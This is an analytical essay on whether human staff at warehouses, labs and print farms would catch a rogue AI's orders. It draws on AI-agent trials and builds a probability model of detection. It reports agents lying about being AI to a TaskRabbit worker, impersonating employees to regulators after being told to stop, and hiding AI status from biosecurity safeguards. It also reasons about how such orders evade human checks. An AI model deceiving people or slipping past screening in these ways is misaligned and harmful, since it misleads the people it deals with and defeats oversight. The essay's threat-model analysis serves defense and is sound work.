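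A duty to report may help most by making clear whose job it is. That was the part of Con-way's training that seemed to help in the 2011 freight case, and it directly addresses the problem in the smoke experiment. A duty does little, though, if the worker notices nothing strange.

### Workers who are not looking for anything

*Traditional Visual Search vs. X-Ray Image Inspection in Students and Professionals* questions whether results from simple laboratory searches, most of which used students and plain shapes, extend even to professional X-ray inspection. Packing and loading are less like those searches still. Wolfe's volunteers missed 30 percent of the tools they were trying to find, while an operator loading plates isn't trying to find anything suspicious.

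A better comparison is an experiment in which participants were not looking for the odd item. Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013), in *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, asked 24 radiologists to search chest scans for lung nodules and added a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, to the last case. Twenty of them (83 percent) did not see it, and eye tracking showed that most of those 20 had looked directly at it. They were experts examining the scans closely, and they seem to have missed the gorilla because they were focused on nodules. An inspector who checks a bracket for warped edges is in a similar position. If anything, the inspector's task is harder, because a bracket made for a harmful purpose looks like any other bracket, while a gorilla in a lung is obviously out of place once seen.

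Knowing what is normal may partly make up for not knowing what to look for. In the experiments reported in *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with 'targetless' search training* (2021), people who practiced on harmless objects, without learning any targets, later told dangerous bags from safe ones better than people who had practiced on the targets. A regular worker at a print farm gets this kind of practice every day, as does an account manager who has dealt with the same 50 laboratories for years. The bank with the stable clientele relied on this familiarity. But another bank found that some tellers knew their customers too well to judge them objectively, which may also have happened at the Malaysian factory.

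This advantage should be larger for strange customers than for strange objects, at least in a print farm, where unfamiliar shapes are routine. It also takes time to acquire, so a recruit who rotates between stations or leaves after a season has no specific thing to look for and little sense of what is usual.

For staff who only handle objects at speed, a miss rate of 30 percent is therefore much too optimistic. The radiologists' 83 percent is closer, and the true figure for an ordinary-looking order could easily be above 95 percent. Staff who talk to customers probably do better, and the tellers' referrals give some reason to take their suspicions seriously. It is still unknown how many bad customers tellers let through, because no bank in FinCEN's reports had tested them with people posing as launderers.

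## What happened when AI agents dealt with workers and suppliers

Since 2023, researchers and companies have let AI agents hire people, run shops and sell printed goods. These trials are a rough version of the test that the banks never ran on their tellers. Some of the people the agents dealt with noticed something odd, but nobody counted those who noticed nothing, so the trials can't give a detection rate. They do show what gave the agents away, and to whom.

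### The worker who asked

The best-known case comes from the *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document OpenAI published with the model in 2023. An agent built on GPT-4 asked a worker on the odd-job website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a picture puzzle that websites use to keep out software. The worker asked whether the agent was a robot. The agent replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

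ARC Evals (now METR) ran the test, and its log, *The TaskRabbit example*, makes the agent look less capable than the short version of the story does. The researchers had told the agent to hire someone and had given it a false name and a debit card. It had no browser, so a researcher typed and clicked for it. The worker first spent a few minutes opening an account for it with a CAPTCHA-solving service, and did not ask why it needed one. When another puzzle blocked the login, the agent planned to pass it to a copy of itself. The researcher replaced this plan with a hint to go back to the worker, who solved one puzzle and only then asked about robots, with a laughing emoji. After hearing the agent's excuse, the worker solved a second puzzle, but the login had timed out and the researcher ended the test.

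The worker therefore noticed something odd but, as far as the log shows, raised it only with the customer. The job paid $20, and the worker had just asked the customer for a review, so had good reason not to press an awkward point. According to an extract in the AI Incident Database, the testers found these versions of GPT-4 ineffective at replicating autonomously. The case is better evidence about the worker than about the model, because the worker is one of the few people in any of these trials who clearly did not know an AI was involved.

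### Shops with an AI in charge

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a small shop that an agent called Claudius ran in the company's San Francisco office in 2025. Claudius, a version of Anthropic's model Claude, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers. Employees of Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, refilled the shelves. They also posed as the wholesaler, so outside suppliers did not have to judge the agent's requests.

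On March 31, Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with someone named Sarah at Andon Labs. When a real employee pointed out that no such person existed, the agent threatened to find another restocking service. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie, and Anthropic's staff reminded it that it had no body. Anyone could have caught the mistake about delivering in person, but catching the one about Sarah required knowing who worked at Andon Labs. A delivery driver told that Sarah had arranged a visit would have had no reason to doubt it.

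The shop did better with newer models and better tools, including a customer database and a display of what each item had cost. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared, according to *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic's account of the second phase. Claudius still could not pay for anything itself, so a human checked each purchase. Employees also stopped two legal mistakes. Claudius was ready to agree to a fixed price for a January delivery of onions until an employee mentioned a 1958 US law against such contracts. It also offered someone $10 an hour to guard the shop, and another employee pointed out that this was below California's minimum wage.

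The employee who knew the law spotted the problem with the onion contract, but a second agent, which Anthropic had installed as the shop's chief executive, had not. Anthropic noted that the two agents shared many blind spots because they ran on the same model.

In all these incidents, people caught the agent by reading its messages, but at least one other mistake was visible in the goods. Claudius charged $3 for a Coke Zero next to a staff fridge where it was free, and kept charging for it after a customer pointed this out.

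Andon Labs opened a store in San Francisco in 2026, run by an agent called Luna. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes human attendants greeting customers and restocking the shelves while Luna handles hiring, prices and vendors. Luna made obvious mistakes. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, it ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put the surplus on sale. It also chose a painter based in Afghanistan for the storefront.

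A less visible mistake lasted for months. One employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts while Luna lost track of the attendance policy it had written. Mint's *In a first, AI boss sacks employee at San Francisco retail store*, which relays reporting by Time, adds that Luna told employees not to worry about being late. Luna recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to look up its own rules and asked what co-founder Petersson admitted was a leading question. The staff presumably knew about the lateness, but they had little reason to complain about a lenient boss. Workers may be slower to report a customer or manager's odd behavior when they benefit from it.

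### Three thousand gloves

The most useful comparison is a café that Andon Labs opened in Stockholm in April 2026. An agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, opened accounts with wholesalers and ordered the supplies. *The barista is human* (Brooks, 2026) reports that Mona bought 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves, four first-aid kits and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account, in which Mona also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. The baristas eventually displayed the strangest purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame."

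The baristas knew what a small café needs, so they could tell that 3,000 gloves were too many. The wholesaler's staff saw the same gloves earlier and evidently shipped them, and neither account mentions a supplier asking about the quantity. A picker would have had little reason to ask, since a clinic or a large kitchen might well order that many. The order was strange only for that customer, like the phenol that Con-way's staff held in Texas. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the wholesaler, because the baristas knew their boss was an AI and expected mistakes. Someone at the warehouse may also have wondered about the gloves and sent them anyway because they were harmless.

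Suppliers did see some of the agent's odd behavior. When Mona made a mistake in an order, it often sent them several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to change or cancel the order. The Stockholm police received an application for outdoor seating with a sketch of the street, which Mona had generated without ever having seen it. The police returned the application for revision. Like Ginkgo's technicians in the GPT-5 trial, they dealt with a flaw in a document they had been given.

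More seriously, Mona posed as an Andon Labs employee when it applied for an alcohol license, and did so again after being told to stop, according to Fresh Cup's *A Company Gave an AI Agent Free Rein to Run a Cafe*. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators. An official would have had to know the employees, or call them, to notice anything wrong with such an email.

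Some suppliers may have avoided these agents. In *On Running a Real Business*, a post about the San Francisco store, the agent Luna mentions vendors who stopped replying. They may have been suspicious, busy or careless about email. A vendor who ignores a strange customer prevents that sale, but nobody else learns about it, and the customer can try another vendor.

Willison objects that the suppliers and the police had not agreed to take part, and that Andon Labs was wasting their time. His objection is reasonable, and it also explains why this kind of evidence is scarce. A fair test of whether suppliers notice an AI has to leave at least some of them uninformed, and he thinks experimenters should not do that unless a person checks each message.

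### T-shirts in one size

The AI Village is a public project by AI Digest in which several AI models use computers and a shared chat room to work toward a goal. In the summer of 2025, four of the models competed to sell merchandise. Their main supplier was Printful, which prints shirts and other goods to order, so this trial came closer than the others to an AI using a print farm.

In AI Digest's *Holiday* (2025), the agents' stores took a total of 44 orders, with $979 in revenue and $255 in profit. To get started, the agents needed to use the details of Adam, one of the organizers, for the steps that required a human, according to Gemini 2.5 Pro in *I’m Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*. There was therefore a responsible person behind the stores.

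After the contest, people in the project's chat room noticed that most of the shirts came in only one size. One viewer had bought a shirt in extra-small, the only size the store offered, and it was too small to wear. The agents had not realized that they had to click on each size separately, and one attempt to fix a shirt left it available only in 5XL. AI Digest used another AI model to summarize these events and warns that its account may contain inaccuracies.

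Whoever printed the extra-small shirt saw nothing unusual, because people order extra-small shirts every day. The mistake was in the store's listing, which production staff had no reason to open. Buyers could see it, and some of the AI Village's buyers were following the agents for fun and knew how to reach them.

### When the customer is openly an AI

Some businesses now expect AI customers. One is RentAHuman, a marketplace where AI agents hire people. In *Hire humans for any task*, RentAHuman now claims more than 787,000 profiles. Early on, the site's counters showed more than 160,000 people for hire and 81 agents posting jobs, according to Financial Express' *Beyond the bot*.

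It is also unclear how many of the jobs come from AI. Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *Is RentAHuman the Future of Labor?* cites a study of 303 postings, of which roughly 32 percent arrived through software interfaces or agent protocols. People could have typed the rest themselves, and even a posting that arrived through software may be a person's idea that an agent passed on.

Workers on such a site learn to expect strange requests. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* calls the site probably a gimmick and describes an offer of $100 to hold up a sign saying that an AI had paid for it. Another client offered $5 for photographs of things an AI would find "fascinating or confusing." After a month of these jobs, a worker would struggle to say what an anomalous order looks like.

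Some companies are setting up ways to order through AI. Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, has announced a service that lets people buy from those shops inside a conversation with an AI, and Ginkgo's cloud lab has an interface for agents. Neither company would want its staff to treat an agent's order as an emergency. People also get used to AI customers and managers quickly. Anthropic's employees spent months trying to trick Claudius and then largely lost interest, and Anthropic said that an AI-run business in the office had become "surprisingly normal."

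The TaskRabbit worker's question, whether the customer was a robot, is therefore becoming less useful. In 2023, a customer that turned out to be software was unusual for that reason alone. A supplier that accepts orders from legitimate agents needs to know whether a person or organization is responsible for the agent, and a worker can't tell that from the order or the agent's manner. An account manager might find out by calling the firm the agent claims to represent, but a packer can't do that unless someone has put the firm's name on the screen.

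### Telling, and being talked round

People are poor at recognizing an AI in conversation even when they try. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), participants chatted by text with a person and an AI at the same time for five minutes, then tried to pick the person. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to play a humanlike character, participants picked it as the person 73 percent of the time. Without that instruction, they picked it 36 percent of the time.

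The participants knew that one of their two chat partners was a machine. A supplier's sales clerk would probably be worse at spotting an AI, because the clerk usually has no such warning and no human to compare it with. But a five-minute chat doesn't include most of what exposed the shopkeeping agents, such as missed deadlines and absurd quantities.

Asking an agent whether it is an AI isn't reliable either. Luna did not always tell job applicants that it was an AI unless they asked, and the GPT-4 agent lied when the worker asked. *Restricting AI Agent Use of Biological Tools* (Barkan, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) found that several leading models misrepresented or concealed being AI systems when they faced safeguards meant to keep them out of biological software.

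An AI agent may also give a suspicious worker a convincing explanation. In the June 2026 preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems out-persuaded debate champions and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Persuading someone to give to charity is different from persuading a clerk to ignore a doubt, especially if the clerk could lose their job over a wrong decision. But the result still weakens the case for relying on staff who deal with customers. They have the best chance of noticing a strange customer, but unlike warehouse pickers, they are also exposed to the customer's arguments.

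AI agents do not always persuade the people they deal with. The UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that an agent had used false identities with a software maintainer, who refused its malicious code. Maintainers normally review code from strangers, so the refusal was closer to routine screening than to an accidental discovery.

### Who already knew

Nearly everyone who caught a mistake in these trials knew that an AI had made it. Anthropic's employees had read about Claudius, the baristas worked in a café that advertised its AI manager, and the buyer of the tiny shirt was following the contest. They were looking for mistakes, many because they enjoyed finding them and some because they were paid to. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes how the company monitored its seven vending machines for deception and other misbehavior, which is a planned check. Warehouse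 staff who receive an order under an ordinary company name would not know that an AI had placed it. The agents were also trying to run shops, and none of the shop trials tested whether staff would recognize an order with a harmful purpose.

The mistakes also probably won't last. Andon Labs blamed Mona's repeated orders on a limited context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. Once an old order dropped out of the window, the agent would place it again. Luna's staff handbook disappeared from its working memory in a similar way. The Next Web says that Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but Andon Labs' own post, reproduced in NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store* (2026), names the newer Opus 4.8. If Andon Labs is right, even the newer model had this problem. Better memory would help, though, and simple record-keeping tools had already improved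 Claudius's trading within months.

A recent trial suggests that agents are improving in discernment as well as trading. The Next Web concludes from the two projects that only their trading improves, which was fair to Claudius in 2025. In the more recent trial, described in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Fortune's journalists tried to fool an Andon Labs agent with a forged letter on hotel letterhead, and the agent turned them down. It did lose track of several orders when dozens of requests arrived together, and it recorded purchases it had not made. Petersson said that such an agent is very good at a single task but gets overwhelmed by a hundred at once. Petersson, who has a company to promote, also said he doubts humans could do much better at running a vending machine.

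The mistakes baristas could see on the shelves came mostly from the AI forgetting things and handling too many jobs at once. An AI that needs only one part or one experiment has less to keep track of, so even today's agents might order it without an obvious mistake. Staff who have learned to recognize an AI by mistakes like ordering 3,000 gloves could then miss such a customer.

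## How fast the human part is shrinking

AI agents will probably make fewer visible mistakes as they improve, and automation may leave fewer people in a position to see the remaining ones. News reports usually measure automation by counting jobs or robots, but neither count measures how closely anyone looks at an order. We need to separate total staff from touches per order and attention per touch, which is the time and thought a worker can give an order while handling it, because a service can gain staff while the other two fall.

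### More workers, fewer touches

An example with invented numbers shows how. A warehouse installs machines that move and sort goods, its business triples, and it hires more people.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Orders a day | 50,000 | 150,000 |
| Touches per order | 6 | 3 |
| Touches a day | 300,000 | 450,000 |
| Touches per handler in an eight-hour shift | 500 | 600 |
| Workers who handle orders | 600 | 750 |
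| Workers who watch and repair machines | 30 | 100 |
| Total staff | 630 | 850 |
| Seconds per touch | 58 | 48 |
| Seconds of handling per order | 346 | 144 |

Half as many people now handle each order at the warehouse, and each order gets 58 percent less human time, even though the robots created jobs there and the staff grew by 35 percent. Most of the new workers handle goods, but 70 of them look after machines and may never touch an order unless something jams.

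### Warehouses

Amazon delivered its millionth robot to a Japanese warehouse in June 2025. The company had about 1.58 million employees, including office staff, at the end of that year, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots* (2026). The Independent's *Amazon Optimus Prime!*, from July 2025, gave 1.56 million and reported that Amazon expected to have as many robots as warehouse staff by the end of 2026. It is unclear whether that has happened. In *Amazon's HR Leader On How Robots Will Work With Humans*, Koetsier (2026) guessed in November that the fleet might have reached 1.5 million. Total staff had not fallen by the end of 2025.

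The Independent also relayed two figures from the Wall Street Journal that are uncertain evidence of people disappearing from the work. The typical Amazon facility had 670 employees, the fewest in 16 years, and the packages shipped per employee had risen from about 175 in 2015 to nearly 3,870. An average per facility also falls when a company opens many small depots. The 22-fold rise in packages per employee is far too large for robots alone to explain, and probably reflects Amazon's move into delivering its own parcels. Spread over 250 working days, 3,870 packages is about 15 a day, which a packer on the slowest target in the Senate committee's list would finish in 12 minutes. The figure divides packages among everyone on the payroll, so it doesn't measure how many people handled each one.

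In October 2025 the New York Times reported on internal documents from Amazon's robotics division. According to TRT World's *Amazon bets on ‘cobots’*, the division aimed to automate up to 75 percent of operations and expected to save the company from hiring about 160,000 people by 2027. Amazon also projected that it would sell twice as many products by 2033 without its staff growing to match. *Amazon's latest round of layoffs hits its robotics unit* (Thubron, 2026) puts the number of US jobs the company would not have to fill by then at more than 600,000. Amazon replied that the documents were incomplete and reflected one team's view, and that it was about to hire 250,000 people for the holidays.

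A year later, Amazon announced more than 300,000 holiday jobs, a rise of 20 percent. This was the first increase in three years, according to Compton (2026) in *Amazon to hire more than 300,000 US workers for holiday shopping rush*. The Straits Times' *Amazon to hire over 300,000 workers for holiday season* cites a forecast that Americans would spend 6.7 percent more online that season, so Amazon's planned hiring was growing faster than the forecast for online spending. This fits poorly with reading the leaked plan as a forecast of layoffs.

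It does not refute the plan, which was about people Amazon would otherwise have hired, a number nobody outside the company knows. The plan's doubling of sales matters more here. If Amazon sold twice as much with the same staff, each item would get half as much human time even if nobody lost a job. Some of the holiday jobs are also temporary, and a worker who arrives in November has little time to learn what a normal order looks like.

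Amazon's warehouse in Tracy, California, resembles the invented example. It opened in 2023 with about 1,000 employees and now has more than 3,000, according to IBTimes UK's *'Who Knows?'* (2026), which relays Business Insider's account of a visit. A spokesperson attributed most of the increase to growing demand, and part of it may be a new building filling up. Over the same period, robots took over much of the moving and sorting. A senior manager estimated that one Robin arm, which picks parcels out of a pile, does the sorting work of two to seven people. So the staff tripled even though people no longer handle many of the parcels at one or more steps.

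Robots also affect how much attention workers can give each item, though by less than the higher picking targets suggest. IBTimes UK describes research by Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran that found 77 percent more minor injuries and 40 percent fewer severe ones at Amazon's robotic warehouses than at its conventional ones, and attributed the minor injuries partly to faster work. In unverified online posts, some workers said their picking targets were two or three times those at conventional sites. Walking takes up about half of a picker's time at a conventional site, so if robots eliminate all the walking, a picker can double the pace without spending less time handling each item. At triple the pace, handling time per item has to fall by a third.

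The rest of the industry shows no clear fall in staff either. UPS, which stores and carries goods for other companies, planned to hire more than 100,000 seasonal workers in 2026, about as many as in earlier years, although it was deliberately handling fewer Amazon parcels. The Straits Times also reports an outplacement firm's estimate that seasonal hiring in logistics and warehousing would be flat. These are plans and estimates for a few busy weeks. They also count workers rather than how often workers handle each order, which could have risen or fallen at UPS.

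### Laboratories

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) defines a self-driving laboratory as one that chooses, carries out and analyzes physical experiments by itself within a set field. The definition doesn't specify how long the laboratory can do this before it needs a person. *Performance metrics to unleash the power of self-driving labs in chemistry and materials science* (Volk and Abolhasani, 2024) proposes ways to measure this.

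Volk and Abolhasani's first measure is the degree of autonomy. In a piecewise system, a person carries data between the machines and the software that picks the next experiment. A semi-closed-loop system transfers the data itself but still needs a person for some physical steps. A closed-loop system needs nobody for either. They add a fourth level for a system that sets its own scientific goals, which no lab had reached when they wrote.

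Their second measure is operational lifetime, and they separate what a system has demonstrated from what it could do in theory. The demonstrated unassisted lifetime is how long it has run with no human help, and the demonstrated assisted lifetime is how long it has run with people refilling and fixing it. If a lab's chemicals spoil after two days but it runs for a month because somebody replaces them every other morning, its unassisted lifetime is two days and its assisted lifetime is a month. The lab could still advertise a month of autonomous operation. For an unwitting checkpoint, the unassisted lifetime is the relevant figure, because it shows the longest the lab has run without needing anyone there.

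Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5 autonomously ran 36,000 protein synthesis experiments*, calls the GPT-5 trial at Ginkgo a closed loop, and the flow of data and designs mostly was one. But people prepared the reagents and loaded and unloaded the plates, so the whole system was semi-closed by Volk and Abolhasani's definition. Its assisted lifetime was at most six months, since staff changed the ingredients between some of the rounds. Its unassisted lifetime was much shorter, though it may have been most of a day, because reactions generally incubated for 20 hours between loading and unloading.

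Carnegie Mellon's cloud lab was likewise designed to run around the clock with technicians on hand to stock it. Narrower systems need less human help. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) mentions an X-ray campaign that, without direct human intervention, mapped the structures formed by a plastic-like material. X-ray measurements use few supplies, so there is less for a person to refill. The paper also warns that a platform's label can hide who is responsible for recovering from a failure, and it lists remote control by a person as one fallback. A lab with no staff on site can therefore still depend on someone watching remotely.

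Jason Kelly, Ginkgo's chief executive, says he wants to get people off the lab bench. In *How Autonomous Labs Will Transform Scientific Research*, an interview with Sequoia Capital, he said the Boston lab had about 50 robots and was expanding to 100, and that the company had sold 97 more to the US Department of Energy. Each robot is a cart with one instrument, an arm and a piece of track that carries samples to the next cart.

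Kelly also said that reagents account for less than 5 percent of research spending today, and people, buildings and other overhead for nearly all the rest. In an efficient robotic lab, he said, reagents would be 90 percent. Taken literally, this means an experiment that now costs $100 and uses $5 of reagents would cost about $5.56. That is an 18-fold saving, well above the tenfold gain in data per dollar that he also mentioned. He was telling investors how he thinks such labs will run, and he did not separate wages from rent. The claim shows what Ginkgo is trying to do, but it is weak evidence of how many technicians the company has already replaced.

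Strateos, one of the main cloud labs, still runs two automated labs in California but has been shifting from selling laboratory time to installing its software in clients' own buildings. The Energy Department's robots will also sit in its own laboratories. Automation can therefore advance quickly in private labs while the services open to outside customers, the ones a rogue AI could order from, grow slowly or keep much of their manual work.

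### Print farms

Print farms have run printers unattended for years, because printing itself needs almost no staff. Builds at i.materialise can last two days or longer, and the MakeXYZ technician who looked for failed prints every morning had presumably left the machines running overnight. But a printer normally stops when its build ends, because somebody has to empty it before it can start again.

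Automatic part removal is meant to let printers run longer without a person. Some desktop printers push the finished part off the plate or print on a moving belt, and others use an arm to swap the full plate for an empty one. A camera can detect a print that has come loose and pause the machine, but a person usually has to clear the failed print before the machine can start again.

Failures therefore limit how long a farm can run alone. Each machine on Markforged's farm made about 14 parts a day. With one part in 12 unusable, a printer has about an even chance of running for 14 hours, or eight parts, without a bad one. This estimate assumes that failures are independent and that the printers ran around the clock. It is pessimistic, because a part with a bad surface still comes off the plate and only a stuck part blocks the next job. Even so, a farm like this could probably run unattended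 for a night, but not for a week. The industrial printers in *Beneath the Layers*, which failed about once a month, could run longer if something other than a person removed the finished parts.

Running a print farm overnight without staff does not by itself remove any touches. If workers clean, inspect and pack the parts the next morning, each part gets the same handling as before, though they may have less time for it with a whole night's output waiting. Touches disappear when a machine takes over a particular job, such as identifying the parts at 3iD. If an automatic remover drops parts into a bin, the unloading touch disappears. The red bracket from i.materialise would then go from seven touches to six, and a worker would still blast, dye, inspect and pack it.

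### Machines that did not work out

Amazon introduced Blue Jay, a robot with several arms hung from the ceiling, in October 2025 and said it could already handle about 75 percent of the types of items its warehouses store. By February 2026 the company had stopped using it, according to an update to its announcement, *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon’s latest robotics and AI technology* (Greenawalt, 2025). BGR's *Amazon Quietly Abandoned Its Robot Innovation* attributes this to high cost, difficult manufacture and trouble fitting the robot into the warehouse. Rushed development may have contributed, since Amazon developed Blue Jay in about a year and earlier arms took more than three. In March 2026 Amazon laid off at least 100 people in its robotics unit.

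Amazon is still pursuing robot arms. *Amazon superó el millón de robots en sus depósitos* (2026), an Infobae article that draws on Ars Technica, reports that the company expected to more than double the number it had in 2026. But Vulcan, the arm with a sense of touch, was working only in Spokane and Hamburg, and Amazon did not plan to use it more widely until 2027. A cancelled robot and a delayed one suggest that picking and stowing will take years longer to automate than moving shelves did, though robots may eventually take over those jobs too.

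Laboratories have a similar difficulty with touch. Xu and colleagues treat handling that depends on contact, such as gripping and pressing, as an unsolved problem for scientific robots. Kelly said in his interview that a scientist drawing up a syrupy liquid sees it moving slowly and eases the pressure with a thumb, while a robot needs the type of liquid specified beforehand. But he considers the problem solved in practice for a lab that owns enough types of liquid-handling machine. King takes a middle position, that machines can already do the separate parts of science but the parts still have to be joined together.

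### The order in which jobs go

Machines took over moving first and then sorting, but people still do some loading and packing, which one would also expect to be automated before repairs, exceptions and customer service. Amazon bought the maker of its shelf-carrying robots in 2012, and Ginkgo's track carries plates. People at Tracy still load vehicles and pack orders, and people at Ginkgo still loaded plates in the GPT-5 trial. In Kent, however, Stroh (2026), in *Behind the scenes of Amazon’s automated Washington warehouse*, found packing technology in use alongside the robots.

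BTW Media says Amazon's robots shift work from walking and lifting to maintenance, monitoring and dealing with exceptions. Amazon claims about 30 percent more maintenance and engineering jobs at its most advanced sites. These jobs differ in how close they bring people to the goods. One former picker at Tracy now coordinates the response when a machine stops or a parcel gets stuck, so she or a colleague may still see the parcel. The Independent describes another former picker who watches mobile robots on a computer in an Arizona office, a job that counts as staff but adds no human handling of the goods.

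Exceptions also keep people busy for now. *Robotar dominerar på Amazons lagergolv* (Stenlund, 2026) lists damaged and mislabeled goods among the things Tracy's robots leave to people. But companies can remove exceptions one at a time, and a person no longer has to look into each one removed. Kelly recalled that Ginkgo's scientists twice left the seals on plates they sent to a pipetting robot, and the pipette got stuck. He decided that an AI model would write the robots' instructions from then on, and that if it made the same mistake, staff would add a line to its instruction file to prevent a repeat.

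Automation may replace the staff who talk to customers sooner than the staff who repair machines. Instant quotes have already replaced the first conversation at i.materialise and, since EstiMate, at Ginkgo. Neither change required solving physical problems such as grip or handling syrup. A print service can calculate a price from the part's shape and material without a language model. Ginkgo's software has to interpret a written protocol, which language models do well. Kelly's own scientists now describe experiments to a model where they might once have gone to an automation engineer, who could have asked why they wanted to run them.

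Amazon's job cuts fit the same trend. Thubron reports that the company had cut about 30,000 corporate jobs since October 2025, roughly a tenth of its office staff, while hiring more people for its warehouses. Amazon attributed the first round partly to AI, but mainly to wanting fewer layers of management. In *Amazon retail division sees job cuts, again*, James (2026) reported hundreds more cuts in retail and human resources that December. It is unclear how many of these people dealt with sellers or buyers, but the staff who open sellers' accounts work in offices, and Amazon's office staff has been shrinking faster than its warehouse staff.

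## What fewer human touches would change for a rogue AI

Halving the number of touches could halve the protection that staff provide, reduce it by about a tenth or leave it unchanged. The effect depends on how often each worker notices something and on whether they all miss the same customers. The simple probability model below shows how, using assumed inputs because nobody has measured the real ones.

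### Two hundred chances, or one chance repeated

Let q be the chance that a single touch leads somebody to stop the order, which requires all four conditions to hold. Suppose a worker has a 50 percent chance of seeing a telling sign, a 10 percent chance of finding it odd and an 80 percent chance of reporting it, and a supervisor has a 50 percent chance of acting on the report. Then q is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 2 percent.

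If each touch stops an order with probability q, the order gets past one touch with probability 1 − q. If the touches are also independent, so that one worker's miss makes the next worker no more or less likely to miss, it gets past n touches with probability (1 − q)^n. The chance that somebody stops it is therefore 1 − (1 − q)^n.

If each touch has a 2 percent chance of stopping an order, the seven people who handle the red bracket would stop it about 13 percent of the time. A rogue AI with a bigger project might place 40 orders that get five touches each, or 200 touches in all. If stopping one order ends the project, staff would end it 98 percent of the time. With 100 touches, that falls to 87 percent, and with five, to 10 percent.

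Treating touches as independent overstates how much extra touches help, because a part that looks like an ordinary bracket to the person unloading the printer will probably look like one to the packer too. Suppose instead that nine in ten malicious customers look ordinary to everyone, so q is zero for them, while the tenth looks strange enough that each touch has a 20 percent chance of stopping the order. The average q is still 2 percent, but 200 touches now stop only 10 percent of malicious customers, because extra touches don't help with the other nine.

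The table also includes a case in between, in which half the customers look ordinary and each touch has a 4 percent chance of stopping a customer from the other half. The average q is the same in all three columns.

| Touches | All equally noticeable | Half look ordinary to everyone | Nine in ten look ordinary to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 98% | 50% | 10% |
| 100 | 87% | 49% | 10% |
| 20 | 33% | 28% | 10% |
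| 5 | 10% | 9% | 7% |
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |

However many touches an order gets, the chance of stopping a malicious customer can't exceed the share of such customers who look odd to somebody. The argument about automation therefore depends on whether workers notice bad orders independently of one another. Going from 200 touches to five lowers the chance of stopping a malicious customer by almost 90 percentage points if all of them are equally noticeable, but by only about three points if nine in ten look ordinary. Both columns give the same figure for a single touch, so testing how often one worker notices a bad order wouldn't show which column is right. The test would have to send the same orders past several workers and see whether they all miss the same ones.

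The result also depends on q, and 2 percent may be far too high for a hurried packer. At an assumed 0.1 percent, 200 independent touches would stop 18 percent of projects, 100 would stop just under 10 percent, and five would stop half a percent. When q is this small, protection falls almost in proportion to the number of touches, although it was lower to begin with.

The Malaysian centrifuge case is strong evidence that human touches aren't fully independent checks. If somebody at the factory had touched each of the 25,442 parts only once, with an independent one-in-1,000 chance of stopping the job each time, the chance of all the parts leaving the factory would have been roughly one in 100 billion, yet they left. Selection bias can't account for such long odds, even though we hear about these factories partly because their staff missed something. The workers had all heard the same story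 about oil and gas, and none of them knew what a centrifuge part looked like, so their thousands of touches probably gave little more protection than one.

Staff act as more independent checks when they see different things. At the American Type Culture Collection, the person who filled Harris's order let it through, but the operator who later took his call became suspicious. A conversation with the customer may therefore add more protection than having several more people handle the same closed box.

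Checks by different workers can also fail together when the same people receive all their reports. If a manager ignores every report, it makes no difference how many workers were suspicious. Another worried employee at Walter Somers would have helped little, since two ministries had already failed to act on what the company told them.

### A thousand wrong flags for each right one

Workers who are quick to suspect bad orders will also suspect some ordinary ones. If one order in 100,000 is bad, and staff flag 8 percent of bad orders and 0.1 percent of ordinary ones, then out of 10 million orders they would flag eight of the 100 bad ones and about 10,000 ordinary ones. Only about one flag in 1,250 would be correct, even though staff are 80 times as likely to flag a bad order as an ordinary one.

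Staff at the hypothetical warehouse that ships 150,000 orders a day would flag about 150 orders daily and be right about once every eight days. Assuming each flag takes 20 minutes to check, the company would need about six full-time investigators. To make one flag in ten correct without missing more of the bad orders, staff would have to flag only about seven ordinary orders in a million instead of 1,000.

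The bank tellers did much better than this. At one bank, about a fifth of their suspicions led to an official report, partly because structuring and similar offenses are fairly common and a bank can file a report without proving anything. Orders from a rogue AI would presumably be much rarer than one in 100,000. But the staff who flagged them would also flag fraudsters and other people with bad intentions, so a company would not be paying investigators only to catch rogue AI.

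False alarms also reduce q. A supervisor who has looked into hundreds of harmless orders will give the next report less attention, and a packer who hears that their last three reports were false alarms may not make a fourth. Battelle's *What are the Components of an Effective Biosecurity Customer Screening Protocol?*, a guide from a research contractor, warns that a screening program is ineffective unless the company then resolves the problem or informs law enforcement. An unplanned check is even weaker, because nobody has the job of dealing with its results.

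### How much there is to lose

These calculations partly support the view that automation removes a real check. Staff hired for other work have stopped dangerous orders, as Con-way's did. If q is small and workers miss different things, each human touch removed reduces the protection by about the same amount.

The best reply is that many of the human touches machines replace are redundant. A sorter, a picker and a truck loader may all see the same barcode or closed box, so removing two of them changes very little. This argument is persuasive for large warehouses but less so for cloud labs, where software is also replacing the first conversation with a customer.

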